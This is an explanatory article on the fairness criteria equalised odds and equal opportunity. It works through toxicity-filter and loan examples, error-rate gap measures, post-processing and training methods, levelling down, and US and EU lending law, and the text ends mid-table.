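# Equalised odds and equal opportunity as fairness metrics, and when changing a group word changes the right answer

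## What do equalised odds and equal opportunity ask of a model?

Equalised odds and equal opportunity are two criteria for judging whether a classifier treats groups of people fairly. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants to approve or decline, or online comments that are toxic or harmless. Both criteria require it to make a given kind of mistake at the same rate for every group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced them for decisions about credit, jobs and education. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to text. That paper came from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that builds tools for moderating online discussion.

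Another way to test a text model is to take a sentence about a gay man, change "gay" to "straight", and see whether the model's answer changes. Researchers often mention this test alongside the error-rate criteria, but the definitions differ, and this section explains the error rates first.

### Outcomes, predictions and error rates

The definitions use three variables for each case. The true outcome, Y, is what the classifier is meant to predict. For a toxicity classifier, Y = 1 if a comment is toxic and Y = 0 if it is harmless. The prediction, Ŷ, is the classifier's output, so Ŷ = 1 if it flags the comment. The protected attribute, A, is a characteristic such as race, sex or religion on which the decision should not unfairly depend. For online comments, A is usually the group the comment mentions.

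Suppose a toxicity filter processes 1,000 comments that mention "gay" and 1,000 that mention "straight". Human raters judge 200 of the "gay" comments and 50 of the "straight" comments toxic. Comparing the filter's output with the raters' labels gives a two-by-two table for each group, and the two are combined here into one table.

| Comments | Flagged | Left online | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gay", toxic | 180 | 20 | 200 |
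| "gay", harmless | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| "straight", toxic | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| "straight", harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The true positive rate is the share of toxic comments that the filter flags. It is 0.90 for both words (180/200 for "gay" and 45/50 for "straight"). The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the filter flags. It is 0.20 for "gay" (160/800) and 0.02 for "straight" (19/950). Some authors instead report the false negative rate, which is one minus the true positive rate, and the true negative rate, which is one minus the false positive rate. The filter therefore catches toxic comments equally well for both words, but it is ten times as likely to flag a harmless comment containing "gay" as one containing "straight".

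These figures are invented, but real systems have shown the same pattern. In the Wikipedia discussion comments that Dixon and colleagues used for training, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of comments overall, and early models gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". Commercial products have done much worse. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five moderation services using test items that included 400 about Jewish people, 200 of them toxic. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 non-toxic items, a false positive rate above 0.9.

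An error rate also depends on the comments and labels used to calculate it. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, warn that the approach assumes reliable labels for every group, which not every application has. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models as hate speech detectors on HateCheck, a suite of short test sentences. One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Much of that gap came from the mix of sentences in HateCheck. Eight of the model's thirteen errors were on slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, and HateCheck contains such sentences for only some groups. On sentences with identical wording for all seven groups, the model's false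 positive rate for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points above the average for the others.

### The two definitions

A classifier satisfies equalised odds if Ŷ and A are independent once Y is fixed. In words: if one already knows that a comment is harmless, learning which group it mentions gives no further information about whether the filter flagged it, and the same holds if one knows that it is toxic. With two groups and two outcomes the condition becomes

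P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates (y = 1) and equal false positive rates (y = 0) across groups. The example filter flags toxic comments at the same rate for both groups (0.90) but harmless comments at different rates (0.20 and 0.02), so it fails equalised odds.

Equal opportunity keeps only half of this. Hardt and colleagues take Y = 1 to be the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan, and require

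P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

Under equal opportunity, people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting it whatever their group. The criterion does not restrict how the lender treats people who would default, so it is weaker than equalised odds and usually reduces accuracy less.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity as replacements for demographic parity, which requires that every group receive positive predictions at the same rate, whatever the true outcomes: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). (Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* also lists the names "statistical parity" and "independence".) They had two objections to demographic parity, which they credit to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues.

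Demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier whenever the outcomes differ by group. If 20% of 1,000 comments mentioning "gay" are toxic and 5% of 1,000 comments mentioning "straight" are, a perfect toxicity filter would flag those shares and fail demographic parity. To pass, it would have to leave 150 toxic comments about gay people online, remove 150 harmless comments about straight people, or do some of each. A perfect classifier (Ŷ = Y) always satisfies equalised odds and equal opportunity.

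The other objection to demographic parity is that it permits clearly unfair treatment. Imagine a filter that flags exactly the 200 toxic comments mentioning "gay" and then picks 200 of the comments mentioning "straight" at random. Both groups have a flag rate of 0.20, so demographic parity holds. But among the "straight" comments, the filter would catch only about 10 of the 50 toxic ones and remove about 190 harmless ones. Hardt and colleagues point out that something like this can happen without malice, when a developer has little training data on one group. Equalised odds would reveal the problem, because the error rates differ between the groups. They also think that requiring equally high accuracy for every group gives developers a reason to collect better data on the groups where the model does badly.

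Demographic parity is still used for toxicity. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) scores 56 language models on 1,000 prompts that mention Black people and 1,000 that mention White people, on the premise that a fair classifier labels both sets toxic equally often. A perfect classifier meets that standard only if both sets contain the same share of toxic prompts. The results also illustrate the objection about unfair treatment. One older Cohere model labels the two sets toxic at rates only 1.0 percentage point apart, but its accuracy is 29.7%. Labelling every prompt toxic would be about as accurate, because 29.4% of the prompts are toxic.

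Equalised odds has a similar weakness. A filter that flags nothing satisfies both criteria because its true and false positive rates are zero for everyone. A filter that flags everything also satisfies them. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this, and aim to find the most accurate classifier among those that meet the criteria. Equal error rates therefore mean little unless we also know how high they are.

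Another common criterion, calibration within groups, starts from the prediction instead of the outcome. It requires that a given score mean the same probability in every group. Of the comments that score 0.7, for example, 70% should be toxic whether they mention "gay" or "straight". The example filter gives only a yes or no, so the comparable check is what share of its flagged comments are toxic. Of the 340 flagged comments mentioning "gay", 180 (53%) are toxic, compared with 45 of the 64 (70%) mentioning "straight". A moderator who trusted every flag equally would be wrong more often about the "gay" comments. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, call calibration an important mathematical property that does not reflect what users experience. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) treats unequal calibration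 as a fairness violation, because any system that acts on scores above a cut-off, or passes uncertain cases to a person, relies on the scores meaning the same thing for everyone. In general, a model cannot be both calibrated within groups and equal in its error rates.

### Which outcome is the favourable one?

To apply equal opportunity, someone has to decide which value of Y is the advantaged outcome. The choice is obvious for a loan but less so for a toxicity filter. Whether a model satisfies the metric depends on this choice.

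Programmers usually code "toxic" as 1. With that coding, equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and the filter passes because the rate is 0.90 in both groups. But people who post comments want them to stay online. If staying online is the favourable result, the people with a claim to it are those who write harmless comments. Their chance of being left alone is 0.80 if they mention "gay" and 0.98 if they mention "straight", so the same filter fails on the same data.

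Published papers use "equal opportunity" in both senses. Beutel and colleagues studied a Google system that acts against content it predicts will breach a product policy. Because being flagged is the bad result for the user, they took equal opportunity to mean equal false positive rates. *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (Pruksachatkun, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) used equal true positive rates for a model that infers people's occupations from their biographies, where a correct match could bring someone a suitable job recommendation. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) uses "equal opportunity" for equal false negative rates, which is equivalent to equal true positive rates, and calls equal false positive rates "predictive equality". When a paper claims that a moderation model satisfies equal opportunity, readers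 therefore have to check whether it compared false positive or true positive rates.

People attacked in a comment also have a stake. They want the filter to catch it, so the true positive rate is what matters to them. Wang and Song found that two of their four models missed hateful statements about women more often than identically worded statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. A check on false positives alone would not have revealed this gap. Pruksachatkun and colleagues chose equalised odds for toxicity because it protects people from both abuse and wrongful removal, although it is harder to satisfy.

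Who is disadvantaged also depends on how a site uses the model's scores, even when the error rates are identical. Dixon and colleagues describe a site that removes every comment above a certain score, so false positives silence people who write the word "gay". If the site instead holds all comments for review and starts with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" come up first and appear online sooner, while everyone else waits.

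### Putting a number on the gap

Real models almost never have exactly equal rates, so researchers need a measure of how unequal they are. For text, Dixon and colleagues proposed summing the gaps over groups. For false positives:

summed gap = Σ |group's false positive rate − overall false positive rate|.

In the example, the filter flags 179 of all 1,750 harmless comments, an overall rate of about 0.102. The group rates differ from this by roughly 0.098 for "gay" and 0.082 for "straight", which add up to 0.18. For true positives, the overall rate is 225/250, or 0.90, the same as in each group, so the sum is 0. Pruksachatkun and colleagues, who use both sums, note that a model with a true positive rate of zero in every group also scores a perfect 0 on the true positive measure. A filter that catches no abuse would therefore score the same on that measure as this one, which catches 90%.

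The sum also grows with the number of groups because, as Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) show in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, the summed versions do not divide by that number. Suppose the example had eight more groups, each with the same figures as "straight". The overall false positive rate would fall to 0.035 and the summed gap would rise from 0.18 to 0.30, though the filter would still single out only one group. The average gap per group would fall from 0.09 to 0.03. Summed gaps from different studies are therefore hard to compare. The 0.508 that Pruksachatkun and colleagues report for a baseline model is a false positive sum of 0.197 plus a true positive sum of 0.311, so it does not mean that any group's error rate was off by half.

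Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, measure departures from equalised odds by the larger of the two gaps between a pair of groups. This measure avoids the growth and gives 0.18 for the example, but it doesn't show whether the smaller gap is zero or nearly as large.

All of these measures subtract one rate from another. Dividing the rates instead can rank models in the opposite order. For example, a second filter might flag 50% of harmless comments mentioning "gay" and 25% of those mentioning "straight". Its gap of 0.25 is worse than the first filter's 0.18, but its ratio of 2 is much better than the first filter's 10.

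Yeh and colleagues examined whether to compare groups' rates by difference or by ratio. They define the ratio gap as one minus the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger, and show that it always equals the difference divided by the larger rate. Since no rate exceeds 1, the ratio gap is never smaller than the difference. A small ratio gap therefore guarantees a small difference, but not the reverse. For example, false positive rates of 0.02 and 0.01 differ by only 0.01, yet one group's harmless cases are wrongly flagged twice as often. The researchers advise using ratios, or reporting both, unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. They also asked five teams that had used one of the two methods why they chose it, and all five had used differences because earlier papers did.

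The advice is sensible for rare errors, but the ratio gap depends on whether the results are expressed as false positive rates or true negative rates. In the example, the false positive rates of 0.20 and 0.02 give a ratio gap of 0.90, while the corresponding true negative rates of 0.80 and 0.98 give a ratio gap of 0.18. The difference is 0.18 either way. Ratios also hide how high the error rates are. Beutel and colleagues reported that their system's false positive rate was 5.3 times as high for one group of users as for everyone else, and 2.18 times as high for another, but withheld the underlying rates as sensitive. A ratio of 5.3 could mean 0.53% against 0.1%, or 53% against 10%. Reporting each group's rates avoids most of these problems.

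Every figure so far also depends on a choice of threshold. Most classifiers give each item a score, and someone picks the threshold above which an item is flagged. A different threshold gives different error rates and different gaps. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's Perspective service missed 75.4% of the hateful items in a collection of mostly implicit hate speech and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Yet a randomly chosen hateful item scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time, so the scores held a good deal of information that the flags did not.

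Hardt and colleagues apply equalised odds to the score itself. If the score is independent of the group A given the true label Y, error rates are equal across groups at every threshold. To turn this idea into a measurement, Borkan and colleagues draw one toxic comment from the group of interest and one from the remaining data, and calculate how often the second has the higher score. Their "average equality gap" is the distance of that frequency from one half. If equal opportunity holds at every threshold, the gap is zero. But a gap of zero guarantees equal opportunity only at some threshold, which may not be the one in use. In one of their simulated cases, a group's scores are more spread out than the rest but have the same average, and none of their five metrics detects the difference.

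### Whose group?

Hardt and colleagues wrote about applicants, and their calculation treats each one as having a single race or sex. When a text involves several people, "equal error rates across groups" has at least three meanings.

- **The group mentioned.** Dixon and colleagues sort comments by the identity terms they contain, because a moderation system seldom has demographic information about authors or readers. The example filter works this way.
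- **The author's group.** Here the comparison is between, say, comments by Black users and comments by everyone else, whatever they are about. Beutel and colleagues compared users in this sense, and could do so only for the small number who had volunteered their demographics.
- **The group of the person described.** A biography has a subject, and a model that guesses occupations may recognise male surgeons more reliably than female ones. Pruksachatkun and colleagues compared true positive rates for men and women in this setting.

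The meanings can coincide, as in "I am a gay man", or differ completely. A filter might have equal error rates for comments mentioning Black and White people and still remove more harmless posts by Black authors, if it reacts to features of African American English in posts that mention no group. A comment that mentions "straight" is also not a typical comment about a straight person. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) describes the habit linguists call marking, in which people write "the gay man" but just "the man", and readers assume he is straight. The paper also considers readers separately, because a text can harm them regardless of who wrote it or appears in it. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) similarly distinguishes the gender of the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the person speaking.

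Explanations of these metrics do not always give the group attribute A a single meaning. Prost and Beutel (2020), in *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*, explain equal opportunity with a comment filter that should not wrongly remove safe comments from one group more than another. In the same paragraph they ask for equal false negative rates, so that the filter does not miss toxic comments against one group more than another. The false positive comparison groups comments by who wrote them, while the false negative comparison groups them by whom they target. Both aims are reasonable, but together they are not equalised odds, which compares both error rates across the same A.

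A group word is a word or phrase that names or implies a protected group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "she". Czarnowska and colleagues also count typically female names. A group swap replaces one group word with another, such as "gay" with "straight", and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. The swap changes the group mentioned and, in a biography, the apparent sex or religion of the person described, but it doesn't change the author or dialect of the text. Swap invariance is the requirement that the model's output stay the same, or nearly the same, after a group swap.

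## How can a model be made to satisfy them, and what does it cost?

A developer whose model fails equalised odds or equal opportunity can change the training data, the training procedure or the finished model's predictions. Hardt and colleagues proposed changing the predictions, which is called post-processing. To design the adjustment, the developer needs a sample of past cases with the model's prediction, the group and the actual outcome for each. To apply it to a new case, the developer needs only the model's output and the group.

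### Adjusting yes-or-no decisions

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a loan, and half of each group would repay. The lender's classifier approves 60% of the women who would repay and 10% of those who would default. For men, the figures are 90% and 20%. On a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, women are at (0.10, 0.60) and men are at (0.20, 0.90). Equalised odds requires the two points to coincide, while equal opportunity requires only that their true positive rates match.

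The lender can move a group's point without retraining, by overriding some decisions at random. Rejecting everyone moves the point to (0, 0), and approving everyone moves it to (1, 1). Reversing every decision would move women to (0.90, 0.40). Randomly mixing these policies with the original decisions can reach any point in the four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), the group's original point, its reversed point and (1, 1). Hardt and colleagues prove that no rule using only the original decision and the group can reach a point outside this region.

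Such a rule consists of four probabilities: the chance of approving a woman whom the classifier approved, the chance of approving a woman whom it rejected, and the same two chances for men. The error rates and the expected loss are all linear in these four numbers. Finding the best rule is therefore a linear program, a standard type of problem that software solves quickly:

minimise E[ℓ(Ỹ, Y)] subject to γ(women) = γ(men), with each γ inside its own group's region.

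Here Ỹ is the adjusted decision, ℓ is the loss assigned to each kind of mistake, and γ is a group's pair of false and true positive rates. Equal opportunity requires only that the true positive rates match.

Under equalised odds, the shared point has to lie where the two regions overlap. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best point is the upper-left corner of the overlap. This is where the line from (0, 0) to the men's point crosses the line from the women's point to (1, 1):

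4.5x = 0.6 + (0.4/0.9)(x − 0.1), which gives x ≈ 0.137 and a height of about 0.616.

To get there, the lender approves a random 4.1% of the women it would have rejected, and keeps each man's approval with probability 0.685.

| Rule | Women: false positive rate, true positive rate | Women: accuracy | Men: false positive rate, true positive rate | Men: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.10, 0.60 | 75% | 0.20, 0.90 | 85% |
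| Equalised odds | 0.137, 0.616 | 74% | 0.137, 0.616 | 74% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.10, 0.60 | 75% | 0.133, 0.60 | 73% |

Under equalised odds, about 8 more creditworthy women get loans, as do 18 more women who will default. About 142 creditworthy men lose their loans. The most accurate equal opportunity rule changes nothing for women and cancels a third of the men's approvals, so 150 creditworthy men lose their loans.

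### Adjusting scores

A score lets the lender choose among approval thresholds, which a yes or no does not. Lowering the threshold step by step raises both the true and the false positive rate, tracing a curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Each group has its own curve, called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The better the score separates people who repay from people who default, the closer the curve comes to the upper-left corner.

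To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender picks a true positive rate and draws a horizontal line at that height. The point where the line meets each group's curve gives that group's threshold, so one fixed threshold per group is enough if the curves have no jumps.

Equalised odds is harder because both groups have to be at the same point, and fixed thresholds can achieve this only where the curves meet. They may meet only at the two ends, where the lender approves nobody or everybody. Anywhere else, the group with the higher curve has to move to a point below it, which usually requires randomising between two thresholds. Applicants above the upper threshold always get the loan, those below the lower one never do, and those in between get it with a fixed probability. At any false positive rate, the highest true positive rate the lender can achieve for both groups is the one on the lower curve,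 so the group whose behaviour the score predicts worst limits the results for everyone.

Random decisions are hard to defend to an applicant, since two men with identical scores can get different answers. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, show that letting the groups' error rates differ slightly can remove the need for random decisions. They choose a maximum difference and find the best thresholds with another linear program. In their illustration, a tolerance of 0.05 is enough to put every group back on the edge of its own region without randomisation.

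### When is post-processing the best available method?

It may seem wasteful to train a model without regard to fairness and repair it afterwards. Hardt and colleagues prove that nothing is lost if the score is "Bayes optimal", meaning that it equals the true probability of the outcome given everything the lender knows about the applicant:

r*(x, a) = E[Y | X = x, A = a],

where X stands for the applicant's features. The most accurate classifier that satisfies equalised odds or equal opportunity can then be a function of this score and the group alone.

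A classifier that uses only the score and group can match the expected loss and each group's error rates of any classifier that uses the whole application. For each applicant, it picks a random application with the same score and group and uses the other classifier's decision on that one. This works because the score already contains all the information the application gives about repayment.

Real scores only approximate the optimal one. Within each group and outcome, the real and optimal scores may place different shares of people above a given threshold. The largest such difference, across all groups, outcomes and thresholds, is d. Hardt and colleagues show that if the loss from each mistake is at most 1, post-processing the real score can bring the expected loss within 2√2 × d of the lowest that any classifier meeting the criterion could achieve. If d is 0.01, the excess loss is at most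 about 0.028.

The bound is reassuring but has limited practical use, because calculating d requires the optimal score, which nobody knows. It also compares the adjusted classifier with the best fair classifier, which may be much worse than the original model.

### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues estimated how much of its maximum profit an imagined lender would keep under different rules, using 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003 for Asian, white, Hispanic and Black people. A person counted as defaulting if they left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. The lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default, so lending to a defaulter costs it about 4.6 times as much as turning away a good borrower.

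| Rule | What the thresholds do | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approve the same share of non-defaulters in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Approve the same share of non-defaulters, and the same share of defaulters, in each group | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Approve the same share of each group | 69.8% |

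The maximum-profit rule sets a separate threshold for each race, so a race-blind rule reduces the lender's profit, though only by 0.7%. But under the race-blind rule, Black people who would repay are much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would repay.

Equalised odds costs the lender almost three times as much as equal opportunity because the scores predict default most accurately for white borrowers. Equal opportunity still lets the lender use that extra accuracy to turn away white applicants who would default, whereas equalised odds makes it classify every group as poorly as the group it predicts worst. The lender also lends more cautiously under equalised odds, which makes loans slightly harder to get for people in every group who would repay.

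These percentages are for a hypothetical lender and depend on its break-even point and on the definition of default. An 18% chance of default on any account corresponds to only about a 2% chance on a particular new loan, and the researchers used the broader definition because it shows the difference between the two criteria more clearly. The ranking of the rules is more informative than the exact percentages.

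### Levelling down

In the loan example, equalised odds made the classifier less accurate for both women and men. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is common in fair machine learning and rarely justified.

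They imagine a system for predicting lung cancer that misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital can catch more of these cases by reclassifying some uncertain Black patients as high risk, but this also leads to unnecessary scans. At some point the extra false alarms become unacceptable while a gap remains. The only way left to close it is to reclassify some white patients as low risk, which leaves more of their cancers undetected and doesn't benefit any Black patients.

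Mittelstadt and colleagues trace this to the usual instruction to make the groups equal while losing as little accuracy as possible. Changing an uncertain prediction reduces accuracy only slightly, and every group has uncertain cases, so the most accurate way to close a gap is to raise one group's rate and lower the other's. They ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and in both the disadvantaged group's rate rose while the advantaged group's fell. They acknowledge that these results do not establish whether the losses were avoidable.

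The toxicity filter from the previous section, with its false positive rates of 20% for "gay" and 2% for "straight", is a more extreme case. If the developer has only its yes-or-no flags and wants equalised odds with as few mistakes as possible, the best solution is to flag nothing. That makes 250 mistakes, all of them toxic comments left online, compared with 375 if the "gay" error rates were used for both groups. If missing a toxic comment counts as twice as bad as removing a harmless one, the best solution is to use the "gay" rates for both. The filter would then remove 190 harmless comments mentioning "straight" instead of 19, and would still remove the same number of harmless comments mentioning "gay", 160. With access to the scores, the developer could instead raise the threshold for comments mentioning "gay", which would restore some of the harmless ones but let more abuse through.

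Whether equal opportunity levels down also depends on how heavily each kind of mistake is weighted. In the loan example, suppose that turning away a good borrower is twice as bad as lending to a defaulter. The best rule then levels up. It leaves decisions about men unchanged and raises the women's true positive rate to 0.90 by approving three-quarters of the women the classifier rejected. However, 78% of the women who would default now get loans, compared with 10% before. Mittelstadt and colleagues favour levelling up by design, with a minimum acceptable rate for every group in place of strict equality. The example suggests that such a minimum can produce many more false positives when the underlying model is poor.

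Hardt and colleagues respond to the complaint that their method makes predictions worse by arguing that it creates an incentive to collect better data. Under an unconstrained or race-blind rule, a lender has little reason to study a small group that its model predicts badly, and creditworthy members of that group bear the consequences. Equalised odds shifts those consequences to the lender. If the lender in the example learned to predict women's repayment as well as men's, both groups would have an accuracy of 85% and equalised odds would not reduce accuracy.

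This incentive works only if the decision maker bears the loss and can reduce it. The lender loses profit, but the 142 creditworthy men lose their loans immediately, whether or not the model ever improves. A website that wrongly removes harmless comments may lose very little. Hardt and colleagues advise using post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option. A lender that follows this advice has already made the improvements that the incentive is meant to encourage.

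### Constraints during training

The main alternative is to make equality part of training. In adversarial training, for example, a second model tries to work out people's group from the first model's predictions, and the first model learns to make accurate predictions that give the group away as little as possible. Other methods give some training examples more weight, or penalise gaps in error rates. (Training a model to ignore group swaps is a different constraint, covered later.)

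Many papers have reported that such methods beat post-processing. Cruz and Hardt tested this with more than 11,000 models, most of which predicted outcomes such as income, employment or health coverage from US census survey data. They argue that earlier comparisons were flawed because they compared post-processing that enforced exact equality with methods that left a gap, and often started from models of different quality. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt first removed the fairness constraint from every model by choosing the most accurate threshold for each group, which they call "unprocessing". They then post-processed the most accurate of these models to each level of equality. On every dataset, the result matched or beat all the other methods, and post-processing took far less computing time than the slowest of them.

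This is strong evidence for tables of data, where standard methods probably come close to the optimal score. Cruz and Hardt did not test text or images. They also cite theoretical counterexamples by Woodworth and colleagues in which post-processing is not the best option.

A more recent comparison is less favourable to the original 2016 method. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight conventional methods on six tasks. The table gives some of the results for predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with sex as the protected attribute. The odds gap is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

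| Method | Odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.259 | 64.6% |
| 2016 post-processing method | 0.028 | 60.9% |
| Adversarial training | 0.329 | 65.0% |
| Adjusting correlations in the training data | 0.051 | 65.1% |
| Changing only predictions near the decision boundary | 0.046 | 64.7% |

Adversarial training made the odds gap larger. On all six tasks, the 2016 method left a smaller gap than adversarial training but was less accurate. Two other methods removed most of the gap here without reducing accuracy. One of them, which changes predictions near the decision boundary, is a form of post-processing.

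These results are compatible with those of Cruz and Hardt. As Li and colleagues used it, the 2016 method changes yes-or-no labels without using the scores, and because it aims for exact equality, it loses accuracy in closing the last few percentage points of the gap between groups. The defendant data are also a weak basis for ranking methods because they come from COMPAS, which Cruz and Hardt deliberately avoided after earlier research found serious measurement problems in it.

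Li and colleagues also tested eight ways of prompting a language model to make the same predictions, most of them using 16 labelled examples. On average, the conventional methods were more accurate than prompting and had an odds gap about half as large. The overall result on the income data was the same with four stronger models, including GPT-5.

A training method can also satisfy a different criterion from the one its designers chose. Souverain, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Fairness in AI Classification*, built a tool that retrains a model with new weights on the training examples. They set it to pursue demographic parity between two age groups when predicting who earns over $50,000. The groups stayed far from parity, with 16% of those aged 17 to 29 and 59% of those aged 29 to 37 predicted to be high earners. But the true positive rates went from 68% and 90% to 89% and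 88%, and the false positive rates from 2% and 20% to 3% and 4%. The model came close to equalised odds mostly by making fewer mistakes, which looks like the opposite of levelling down. However, these rates come from the sample used for training and may not hold for new people.

In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) studied more than a dozen language models trained to detect toxic comments, and compared comments that mention religion, race or gender with comments that don't. They found that the 2016 post-processing method was effective at enforcing equalised odds but did not let them trade some equality for accuracy. A newer post-processing method that adjusts scores allowed this trade-off, and in one case it halved the equalised odds gap for religion while reducing accuracy by only 2%.

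### Is it legal to use the group when making a decision?

Post-processing requires the decision maker to know each person's group and act on it. In the loan example, a woman the classifier approves always gets her loan, while a man it approves is refused almost a third of the time. Treating people less favourably because of their sex or race is disparate treatment in US law and direct discrimination in European law.

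The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issues Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the regulation's current text, a lender "shall not take a prohibited basis into account" in any system for evaluating creditworthiness, unless the Act or the regulation provides an exception. Race and sex are both prohibited bases, so setting separate thresholds by race or sex appears to be unlawful in ordinary lending.

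Until this year, Regulation B also contained an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. This gave lenders a legal reason to check whether a race-blind model was shutting out creditworthy Black applicants. According to the summary on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, a final rule of 22 April 2026 removed the test and stated that the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. The rule also stopped lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which serve disadvantaged groups, and so closed an exception that might have allowed some corrective thresholds.

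Applying constraints during training avoids using the group when making decisions, but this may not be legally safe either. Regulation B still covers neutral criteria that act as proxies for protected characteristics, if they are designed or applied with the intention to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. A regulator could argue that a model trained to raise one group's approval rate fits this description.

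The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but it may not last. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that courts may not agree with the CFPB's interpretation. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes. Rouzer (2026) announced the lawsuit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to represent the plaintiffs. It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

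Other US agencies have made similar changes. Berry (2026) reported in August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. Later that month, Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* that seven agencies had withdrawn guidance encouraging special purpose credit programmes.

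EU law prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral practice puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. In the Test-Achats case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers use statistics to charge men and women different premiums. A lender in the EU could therefore face a claim over separate thresholds, or over a single threshold that excludes one group more than others. However, the Racial Equality Directive lets member states adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to race, which may leave room for corrective thresholds where national law provides for them.

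These credit rules protect applicants, so they do not apply to a filter that sets different thresholds according to which group a comment mentions. Such a filter can detect the group word in the comment and needs no data on the writer's race, sex or religion.

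## What can equal error rates not show?

To check equalised odds or equal opportunity, an auditor needs only the prediction, true outcome and group for each case. In a 2016 paper, Hardt and colleagues called such criteria "oblivious" because they ignore what the input features mean and how the model uses them. An auditor can therefore apply them to a model whose workings are secret. But Hardt and colleagues also proved that no oblivious criterion can distinguish between two situations that many people would judge very differently.

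### Two lenders with identical statistics

Imagine two groups of equal size. In one group 88% of people would repay a loan, and in the other 12% would. (The extreme figures keep the algebra simple.)

In Scenario I, the lender sees each applicant's financial record and the language they speak at home. The language reveals the applicant's group but has no other connection with repayment. Financial records are similar across groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. A score that uses only the record therefore satisfies equalised odds. But the most accurate score also uses group membership, by adding points for the language of the group that repays more often.

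In Scenario II, the chance of repayment depends only on income, and one group earns more than the other. The best score is income. It fails equalised odds because, among people who would repay, members of the richer group have higher incomes on average.

Many people would object to the points for language and accept the use of income. Yet both scenarios can produce exactly the same statistics. Let the outcome Y and the group A each be 1 or −1. In the shortcut scenario, the odds of repayment are e^(2A) before the lender looks at the record. The record is Y plus random noise from a standard normal distribution, so by Bayes' rule a record of x multiplies the odds by e^(2x):

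odds of repayment = e^(2A) × e^(2x) = e^(2(x + A)).

The best score is therefore x + A, the record plus a bonus or penalty for the group. Suppose that, in the income scenario, income is measured on a scale centred on zero, incomes within each group have the same distribution as x + A, and a person with income s has repayment odds of e^(2s). The outcome, the group and the best score then have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. This remains true if we include the best score that satisfies equalised odds, because it equals the best score minus A in both scenarios.

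If the lender approves everyone with a score above zero, the normal distribution gives these results in both scenarios:

| Score | Group that repays more: true positive rate, false positive rate | Group that repays less: true positive rate, false positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 98%, 50% | 50%, 2% | 92% |
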